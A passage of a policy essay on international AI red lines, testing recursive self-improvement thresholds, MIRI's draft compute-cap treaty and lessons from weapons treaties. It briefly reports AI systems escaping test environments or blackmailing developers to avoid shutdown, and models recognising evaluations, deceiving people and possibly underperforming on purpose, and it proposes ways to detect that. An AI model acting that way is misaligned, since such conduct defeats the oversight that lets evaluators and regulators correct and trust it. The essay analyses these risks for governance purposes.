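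Türk also offered a rough test, under which an AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) records that both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced such escapes, so by that standard AI has already crossed the line. A week after the speech, Türk wrote in an open letter that voluntary company self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". He cannot make governments negotiate, though, and his office can do little more than keep urging them to.

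CeSIA and The Future Society returned to the General Assembly on 24 September with a third group, AI Safety Connect, to ask for one specific limit. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the three groups urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits on recursive self-improvement, and the groups want governments to use those limits to build a common, independently verified threshold.

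The groups want an independent authority that can make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including systems used only inside the company, which closes the gap in the Beijing scheme. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish what they found, and governments would prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis. The groups do not suggest a figure for the threshold. Starting from the companies' own limits would save time, but the companies chose those limits knowing they would have to follow them. Because the limit would end once self-improvement is safe, it is closer to a pause on one activity than to a red line in the strict sense.

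Governments are not meeting the call's end-of-2026 deadline. As of early December, they had not agreed on any set of red lines with a means of enforcement. In September, AI Safety Connect and its partners were still asking them to open negotiations, which the organisers had originally hoped would be under way by the end of the year. More than 27 heads of state and government called that month for AI to remain under human control, but they left the thresholds and the verifying authority to later negotiation. The UN will hold its next global dialogue on AI in May 2027, five months after the deadline, according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. A resolution or ministerial statement in the last weeks of December could still meet the organisers' softer target, but the target in the text of the call is out of reach.

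The organisers have met diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops, where they report that the same six areas of risk kept coming up independently. Agreeing on areas of risk is the easy part, however, and the people who attend a workshop on red lines are not a random sample of governments.

### Turning one line into a test

The hard part is writing a rule that an inspector could apply. The most important red line in the September statement, for example, prohibits significant self-improvement without human authorisation. A testable version needs a measure, a level, a safety margin, a tester and a consequence. The choices below are invented, but they start from real measurements.

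| Part of the rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of 400 secret AI research tasks, each two to four hours long for a skilled person, that a model completes without help |
| Red line | 80 percent |
| Safety margin | 20 points, so the developer must stop at 60 percent |
| Tester | Independent evaluators inside the company, testing every three months |
| Consequence | No use of the model for AI research, and no training of a stronger one, until an international authority approves |

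OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46 percent of the research tasks of this length that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. This measure is close to what the red line is about, and the tasks are real work.

But the average depends heavily on which tasks people assign. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If four-fifths of a company's tasks were monitoring and the rest were this kind of coding, its agents would score 68 percent, compared with 36 percent if the proportions were reversed. A company near the limit could get under it by changing which tasks it assigned, so the authority has to fix the mix of tasks, and any mix will favour some labs over others.

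Somebody also has to decide what counts as a success. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's earlier charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, completes 46, fails 34 and has an uncertain outcome on 20. Its success rate is 46 percent if testers count the uncertain tasks as failures and 58 percent if they leave them out. Under the rule above, that difference covers nearly the whole range between business as usual and a halt.

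A regulator could instead measure how much AI speeds up a company's overall progress, which is what people fear. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated AI had roughly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the legal limit were 2.5 times, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had exceeded it.

The level of the red line depends on how much acceleration is too much. Suppose agents do a share *p* of all research work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. It goes twice as fast at 50 percent, five times as fast at 80 percent and ten times as fast at 90 percent. A red line at 80 percent therefore amounts to judging that the world can handle at most a fivefold speed-up, which no experiment can confirm.

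The formula probably overstates the speed-up, because experiments also need chips and the tasks left to people tend to be the difficult ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model might pass 80 percent of short tasks and still be bad at choosing what to work on next.

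Davidson (2026) explains in *Updates from METR report* that AI could fully automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. An explosion would require each gain in ability to produce enough extra research to bring the next gain sooner, even with a fixed stock of chips, and a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent this. Davidson thinks recent evidence makes full automation look much closer and an explosion moderately more likely. A test of which tasks AI can complete unaided gives some evidence about full automation but very little about an explosion, so negotiators who cared only about an explosion would want a different test, which nobody has yet built.

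The margin between the test result and the red line should be 20 points. About 10 of these cover progress during the three months between tests, since OpenAI's figure rose by 23 points in seven months. Another 5 cover chance, which can move a score near 60 percent by about 5 points either way on a test of 400 tasks. The last 5 are a guess at how much skill the testers fail to bring out.

If OpenAI's agents also scored 46 percent on the official tasks, and the score kept rising by the same number of points each month, OpenAI would have to stop around the end of February 2027. If the score instead kept doubling every seven months, it would have to stop in early January. At that rate, a model's score could also rise from 60 to 81 percent between two tests, which would use up the whole margin even before allowing for any errors. Two data points are too few to tell which path is right. Without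 a margin, OpenAI could continue until between April and August.

Another defensible reading of the sentence about self-improvement would set the red line by METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and finds that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it could grow by a factor of 1.8 between quarterly tests, so if the red line were 160 hours, or a month of full-time work, the developer would have to stop at about 90 hours. On the current trend, models would reach 90 hours around the end of May 2027, some three to five months later than under the first rule.

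Companies should not test their own models, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that even a good outside evaluator is not enough. METR had unusually deep access, but Anthropic had the right to make the redactions mentioned earlier. Its stated reason, to avoid helping other AI developers, is reasonable. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and which conclusions depended on them, but a rival government would still have to take METR's word for the result. An agreement between the United States and China needs something better. One option is for evaluators chosen by both sides to see everything and report only whether the model passed.

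**The consequence** in the table is a halt on one kind of work because it would be hard to set a fine high enough to deter breaches. The fine would have to offset the chance that inspectors miss a breach, as in the prisoner's dilemma earlier, and a secret lead in AI could be worth billions of dollars.

The rule must also specify who can give the "human authorisation", so that an engineer's routine approval is not enough. The table gives this power to an international authority, which turns the red line into a licensing scheme. The original sentence already allowed self-improvement with permission, so licensing does not weaken an absolute prohibition.

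### How a test can miss a crossing

A test can greatly underestimate what a model can do if the tester gives it poor tools, clumsy instructions or too little time. Researchers call this weak elicitation, and a small budget can also cause it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. An inspector with a few hundred dollars per test would be measuring a weaker system than the one the company uses every day, even though the model is the same. The rule should therefore require the company to give testers the same budget and tools as its own best researchers.

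Models can also recognise that they are being tested. UN India reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the July dialogue in Geneva that frontier models had shown this ability in tests, along with an ability to deceive people. A model that recognised a test of dangerous skills could do badly on purpose, and the inspector would then learn nothing from a low score, even after more tests of the same kind.

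To check whether a model deliberately underperforms on official tasks, evaluators could compare its score with company records of its everyday work. This may help because a model is less likely to respond as if it is being tested when an engineer asks it to fix an ordinary training script. A model that completes 70 percent of its everyday tasks but 45 percent of similar official ones needs investigating, whatever the threshold is. The comparison only works if the company keeps honest records and the evaluators can read them.

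Even an honest test can come too late. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lets models attack simulated computer networks to see how far they get. In April 2026 a model beat the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The conditions favoured the models, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start, but an earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded there. Success on that network went from never to always within a few model releases, whereas a 20-point margin assumes a steady climb. An inspector watching only that network would have had no warning.

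These results also make it hard to argue that today's best models comply with the Beijing list, which said less than three years ago that no AI system should be *able* to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. No government has set up a body to declare a breach. The Global Call's example is easier to comply with because it prohibits only the uncontrolled release of such systems.

### Principle first, numbers later

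The obvious complaint about the ten examples is that they are vague and have little in common. They depend largely on the words "significantly", "critical" and "meaningful", which have no agreed meaning. An inspector who can tell whether a model designs better models has no special skill in finding child abuse images or examining a nuclear command system. Mixing the harms in one treaty also loses votes. A government that relies on mass surveillance might accept a limit on self-improving AI, but not in a treaty that also bans its own police methods.

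The organisers reply that agreement on the principle comes first and that red lines are the "lowest common denominator" on which rival states can agree. If campaigners had proposed a numerical threshold in 2025, it would probably have been a bad one, and governments would have argued about the number rather than the danger. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes how experts could make the lines precise later, by marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then working through the cases in between until little grey area remains.

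A red line on self-improvement would clearly allow a model to adjust one setting at an engineer's request and clearly forbid it to design, train and release its successor overnight. Nearly everything frontier labs now do with AI agents falls between these extremes. Diplomats working at their usual pace would need years to work through those cases, while the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, as measured by METR, doubles every few months.

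Governments can also agree on a principle and then not act on it. The organisers note that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Five years later Türk described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool of repression and named Angola, Myanmar and Serbia as examples. He did not say how much of this surveillance uses AI, but the recommendation has evidently not deterred governments from surveillance.

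The organisers are right that a campaign should not try to fix the numbers, but wrong if they think governments can safely leave them for later. In the example above, whether OpenAI stops in early 2027 or carries on depends on the 60 percent figure, and two governments could sign the same sentence about self-improvement while expecting opposite results. They could avoid this by agreeing on both the principle and a body with the power to set and change the number. AI Safety Connect and its partners have moved in this direction by asking for talks on the thresholds and the authority at the same time. Surveillance, child safety and autonomous weapons would then need separate agreements, with inspectors who know those subjects.

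## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would prevent superintelligence mainly by capping training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition of states that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could still use existing models. The draft has fifteen articles. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same limits as the full text.

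### What members could not train

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or to let anyone else do so on their territory. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test for. In practice, the definition would matter less than the coalition's presumption that anyone who trains AI beyond the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are building.

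Article IV sets those limits by training compute.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Post-training is further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at programming. The draft counts all new training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. No treaty can recall the copies people have downloaded, so Scher and colleagues try to stop people from making these models much stronger.

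A developer training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show officials all its code and data and use only techniques on an approved list. It would then need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse. A Brazilian hospital that wanted to train a large model on its scans might therefore need both American and Chinese approval. The coalition's technical staff could exempt safe kinds of work, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, is less strict. It would normally let developers go ahead if the authorities had not replied within 30 days.

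### How much computing the limits allow

Article V lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored facilities. If each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of that capacity, 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, six months to reach 10²³ and five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days for the lowest limit and two years for the highest because they assume 50 percent use and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed.

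The cluster rule protects the 10²⁴ limit fairly well, because an unmonitored cluster would take years to reach it and few people would spend that long on one training run. It protects the post-training limit much less well, since the same cluster could pass that limit in six months, or in about ten weeks on Scher and colleagues' assumptions. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A small company could download a strong model and illegally train it further without owning enough chips to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the threshold to 8 H100s, but that would only double the time needed.

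The 10²⁴ limit is low by current standards. When Scher and colleagues chose it, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used three times as much compute to train its V3 model. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Developers seldom publish figures for their newest models, but the size of their data centres allows a rough estimate. A centre with 100,000 H100s at 40 percent use would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours. In 90 days it would perform about 3 × 10²⁶, or 300 times the limit. The treaty would therefore reduce the scale of training, not just freeze it. A leading company could keep selling its best model, but it could not legally train another one like it from scratch.

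Scher and colleagues defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also wanted a buffer against better algorithms.

### Finding the chips

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a registered, monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. A cluster would also be covered if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, however slow they were. This memory rule is meant to make it harder to spread a training run over many small sites. The version of the treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website doesn't include it.

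The draft treaty counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are, to stop developers from evading its limits by splitting a training run among small clusters. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s, which would cost about $10 million in total, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Enforcing the rule would require someone to notice that the clusters were working together. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. In an appendix, they expect the registration of 16-chip clusters to take until the second year, although Article V sets a 120-day deadline.

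They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If inspectors missed just 1,000 of those, the owners could reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a month.

Under Article VI, officials would track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Factories that they cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the chips are doing, using methods that range from cameras to repeating a declared calculation. The article would also require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

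### What better algorithms do to the limit

To judge how quickly better training methods would weaken a fixed limit, Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. The table applies that rate to a treaty that takes effect today and never changes its limits.

| Years later | Run today that would match a 10²⁴ FLOP run then | Limit that would hold capability steady | H100s that could do the work of 16 today |
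|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

After five years, developers could legally train a model close to what 100,000 H100s can train in 90 days today. The coalition could prevent this by lowering the limit every year, but it would also have to keep reducing the size of the clusters that people may own without supervision. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers. At this rate, after three and a half to five years a home computer could do what a 16-chip cluster does today. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

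Progress may also be faster now, because the 2024 estimate predates most of the help researchers get from AI. If AI doubled the pace of these gains, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic's progress as a whole, compute needs would fall to a ninth of their previous level each year, and the five years of progress in the table would take two and a half years.

Scher and colleagues chose the draft's figures with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind, and the figures are already out of date. Even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress, a limit with the same effect in December 2026 would be about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The head of the coalition's technical staff could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

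### The ban on research

Article VIII is meant to stop this erosion by restricting research on much better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The coalition would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

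Each member would set up an agency to penalise offenders. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in former AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. A determined government could monitor that many people. But millions of people, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and some new training methods might require only a few such people and an ordinary computer.

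Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think it is unavoidable here because the steady progress shown in the table would undo any limit on compute. A single discovery could also undo a limit with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of about 7, the equivalent of nearly two years of progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need very few chips.

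The arithmetic supports Article VIII's restrictions on research if the halt must last decades, since no fixed limit could stay effective through that much progress. The case is less clear for a short halt. Governments that wanted only two years could drop Article VIII, set the limit nine times lower and accept the risk of a sudden discovery. How much research is worth giving up therefore depends on how long the halt has to last, which depends on how hard it is to align a superintelligence. Experts disagree widely about how hard that is.

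The current wording may also allow the gradual progress that the ban should stop. It covers methods that would "dramatically reduce" the compute needed, while the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website covers any gain in efficiency. Thirty-seven improvements of 3 percent each would nearly triple efficiency, though none would be dramatic on its own. The current wording allows more harmless research, but it requires the coalition to judge a long series of small improvements.

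A more serious problem is that AI systems now do research themselves. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so they concentrated on training. That judgement looks dated now that OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks unaided. Companies could keep running such agents in monitored data centres, and interviews with human researchers might not reveal what the agents were working on. Scher and colleagues write that models able to automate much of AI development would require controls on their use, which would be more invasive than controls on training. Current models are at least close to that point, but the draft does not work out what those controls would be.

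Article VIII would face legal trouble in the United States as well. The nearest American precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates the right to free speech.

Some readers will also worry about letting governments track scientists and computers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They may be right about the larger danger, but an agency that monitors researchers' jobs could still do a lot of harm in a country without independent courts.

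### A council of two

Article III gives control of the treaty to an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China, who could admit others. The council would appoint a Director-General to run the technical staff, and each member could veto the staff's decisions. In the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the council instead has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and takes most decisions by majority.

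The smaller council is probably easier to set up, since neither the United States nor China would want other countries to outvote it on its own security. But it gives those countries very little say. Under Article XIV, the United States and China could together amend the treaty for all members, while the others could only make recommendations. Taiwan, despite its importance in chip-making, would not even be a formal member. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

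The council would probably also deadlock when the members most needed it. Suppose American intelligence found signs of a secret data centre in China. Article X allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but both council members must agree, so China could refuse. Article XI lets the council punish violations with sanctions or the loss of chips, but China could block that too. The United States could protect its own sites in the same way. If the council had 15 members and voted by majority, neither country could block action alone.

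Scher and colleagues expect each power to rely heavily on its own satellites and spies, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers. These sources could strengthen a government's suspicion but could not get an inspector into a site, so that government would have to choose between doing nothing and acting alone.

### States that stay out, and the use of force

The draft has to address countries that do not join, because a halt in only a few countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and everyone else continued, the next contender would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

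Countries outside the treaty would therefore lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and might face sanctions. Members could buy chips and run large data centres under supervision. This is a good deal for most governments, since they have no realistic prospect of building a superintelligence first. It is less attractive to a state that already has many chips or thinks the danger is exaggerated.

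If such a state went ahead, Article XII would allow force. Any member with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence, inside or outside the coalition, could sabotage it by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would also have to limit harm to civilians where practical, explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

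States outside the treaty would have made no such promise, although they are among the most likely targets. A nuclear-armed state that never joined could treat an air strike on its data centre as an ordinary act of war. The promise looks weak even between members, since it is hard to imagine China accepting an American strike on Chinese soil because of a treaty clause. The Executive Council would review each attack, but either of its two members could block a finding against itself.

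Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a danger like this whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that explicit rules make the threat of action more credible and limit its abuse. They point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. The strikes support the claim that governments use force without a treaty, but they do not show that a treaty would restrain them. Article XII could make an attack easier by giving it legal cover based on one government's reading of the evidence. Other strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without any ban on development.

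The draft needs this threat partly because it leaves so many chips in place. A member that expelled the inspectors could resume frontier training in its existing data centres almost at once. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues kept both so that people could go on using today's AI. That is a reasonable trade-off, but it leaves other states little time to respond before they have to consider force.

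### How the halt would end

Article XV gives the agreement no end date. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still face force afterwards. A small country might comply, but it is unclear who would make the United States or China do so. Scher and colleagues suggest possible additions to the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

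Before the halt ends for everyone, Scher and colleagues would want to see several years of success in solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Any further development might then take place in a single project under global supervision. They leave the details open, and none of the fifteen articles makes these conditions binding. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force even if the other thought it safe to lift.

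The plan for reaching those conditions also lacks detail. Once the treaty is in force, the world would work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power, but the articles do not assign this work to anyone. Scientists could still study existing models, which partly answers Amodei's worry that a halt would leave nothing useful to work on. Because the treaty also restricts improvements to algorithms and chips, a sudden leap in AI capabilities would be less likely when it ended than after a halt to training alone.

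Scher and colleagues think that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some people at AI companies hope to speed up alignment research by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, since an AI good enough to solve alignment might itself be misaligned. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but a weaker reason to leave out of the treaty any procedure for judging whether the plan had worked.

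### Two milder designs

The 2023 compute-cap treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil also sets its main limit, the "Moratorium Threshold", at 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers that exceed a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in about a month at 40 percent utilization, would have to follow national rules on matters such as security and outside audits. The treaty does not ban research and has no clause on military action. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council.

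This treaty is stricter than MIRI's agreement in one respect, because it forbids members to possess or use systems above the Moratorium Threshold, as well as to develop them. Read literally, it would outlaw GPT-4 and most of the leading models since, which MIRI's agreement would let people keep using.

Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the main limit. If the treaty did not ban research, they would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year to keep up with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. After a little over six years, the limit would fall to 10²¹ FLOP, and inspectors would have to look for single chips.

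The 2023 treaty is clearer about how its moratorium would end. An international agency would study how to control very powerful AI, and could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), in a companion paper the two people who proposed the treaty also called for an international lab, the Multinational AGI Consortium, to be the only place allowed to build models above 10²⁴ FLOP. One risk of letting the agency end the moratorium is that, if it hopes to build superintelligence, it may be too ready to decide that it can do so safely.

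Scholefield and colleagues review the treaty proposals since 2023 and recommend something less drastic. Models above a compute threshold would face strict oversight, but not an automatic ban. Auditors would examine the models and each developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the three authors work, says the treaty should ideally cover military models and would need both the United States and China to be effective.

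Governments would find this easier to sign, because development could continue for as long as the institutes were satisfied. But the institutes would need good tests, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. They cite the UK institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss Righetti's argument that a poor score on a test of biology knowledge is reassuring, but a good score does not prove that a model could help a novice build a weapon.

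How much the oversight treaty would stop depends on who bears the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe, as Miotti and Wasil want, the treaty could stop nearly as much as a ban. To enforce the main limit in MIRI's agreement, inspectors only have to measure compute, so they don't have to settle whether a model is safe. However, that limit would also stop harmless large models unless the coalition exempted them.

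### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They write that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. MIRI adds that political will can appear suddenly, for example after an alarming near miss.

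This amounts to predicting that well-informed governments would be in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. But a government could study the same evidence, estimate the risk at 1 percent and still prefer to race. The draft gives such a government little reason to join except the threat of sanctions or force, and a coalition could hardly use either to compel the United States or China.

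Scher and colleagues describe how the two powers might work up to the treaty in stages. They could begin by promising not to be the first to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and by tracking chips and AI research. Later they would set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. Finally, they would negotiate binding limits and try out inspections together.

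This route is more believable than a sudden halt, but Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes a halt harder to enforce. If the stages took five years and algorithms improved threefold each year, a limit with the same effect as 10²⁴ FLOP today would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that in roughly a week, and the draft does not require monitoring at that level. Governments that want to keep the option of a halt would have to start tracking chips now. Scher and colleagues also recommend this, and it would not commit anyone to the rest of the treaty.

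## How compliance could be checked, and what weapons treaties show

Governments have more than fifty years of experience checking, or failing to check, each other's promises about weapons of mass destruction. People who design AI agreements borrow mostly from four treaties, which had very different results.

### Four weapons treaties

The **Biological Weapons Convention**, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could do little more than complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet government expanded its weapons programme behind a civilian front organisation, Biopreparat, and the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military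 plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets.

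The **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty**, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and bases. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the missiles being destroyed and continuously monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. By mid-1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The banned SS-20 looked just like the permitted SS-25 from outside, which made checking harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States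 withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Under the **Chemical Weapons Convention**, in force since 1997, members declare their stocks and factories to an international organisation that inspects them and oversees destruction. By July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But international investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017, so either the declaration had been incomplete or production had resumed. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever used this power.

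The **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let five countries keep nuclear weapons. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted "safeguards", under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures their nuclear material and compares it with their records. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a further inspection, froze its reactor under a deal with the United States in 1994, and expelled the inspectors when that deal collapsed in 2002. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

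### What went with compliance

Between 1988 and 1991 the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty on schedule, while running a huge biological weapons programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Only the INF Treaty had inspectors, which suggests that they matter. But missiles are also much easier to count than anthrax cultures, and a fermenter that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. The Soviet leadership had also decided that it could do without the missiles, so its acceptance of inspectors may have been partly a sign that it meant to comply, rather than the reason it did.

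Inspectors have been most effective at checking what governments declared. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked on a bomb in secret, and members later agreed to stronger inspection rights. An AI agreement that covered only registered data centres could likewise miss secret work at unregistered ones.

In North Korea, inspectors caught the discrepancy a decade before the country left the treaty, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that enforcement of nuclear and chemical inspection regimes in general remains hard when tensions between states are high.

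AI chips, like uranium centrifuges, can do both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors can tell whether a centrifuge is enriching uranium for a power station or a bomb by measuring the product, but there is no comparable sample to measure for a dangerous AI ability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that weapons inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, and that AI has no similar way of detecting harm before it happens. This is a good objection to red lines on capability but a weaker one to caps on compute, since inspectors can count chips.

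AI models are harder to inspect than missiles for two other reasons. An inspector who can read a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could steal the whole model, while counting missiles reveals only how many there are. Dismantling a missile also eliminates it, but a company that deletes a model in front of witnesses may still have a copy elsewhere.

The AI chip supply chain, however, makes inspectors' work easier. TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory used in the leading AI chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A new AI chip factory would be much harder to hide than a fermenter.

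### Six layers of checking

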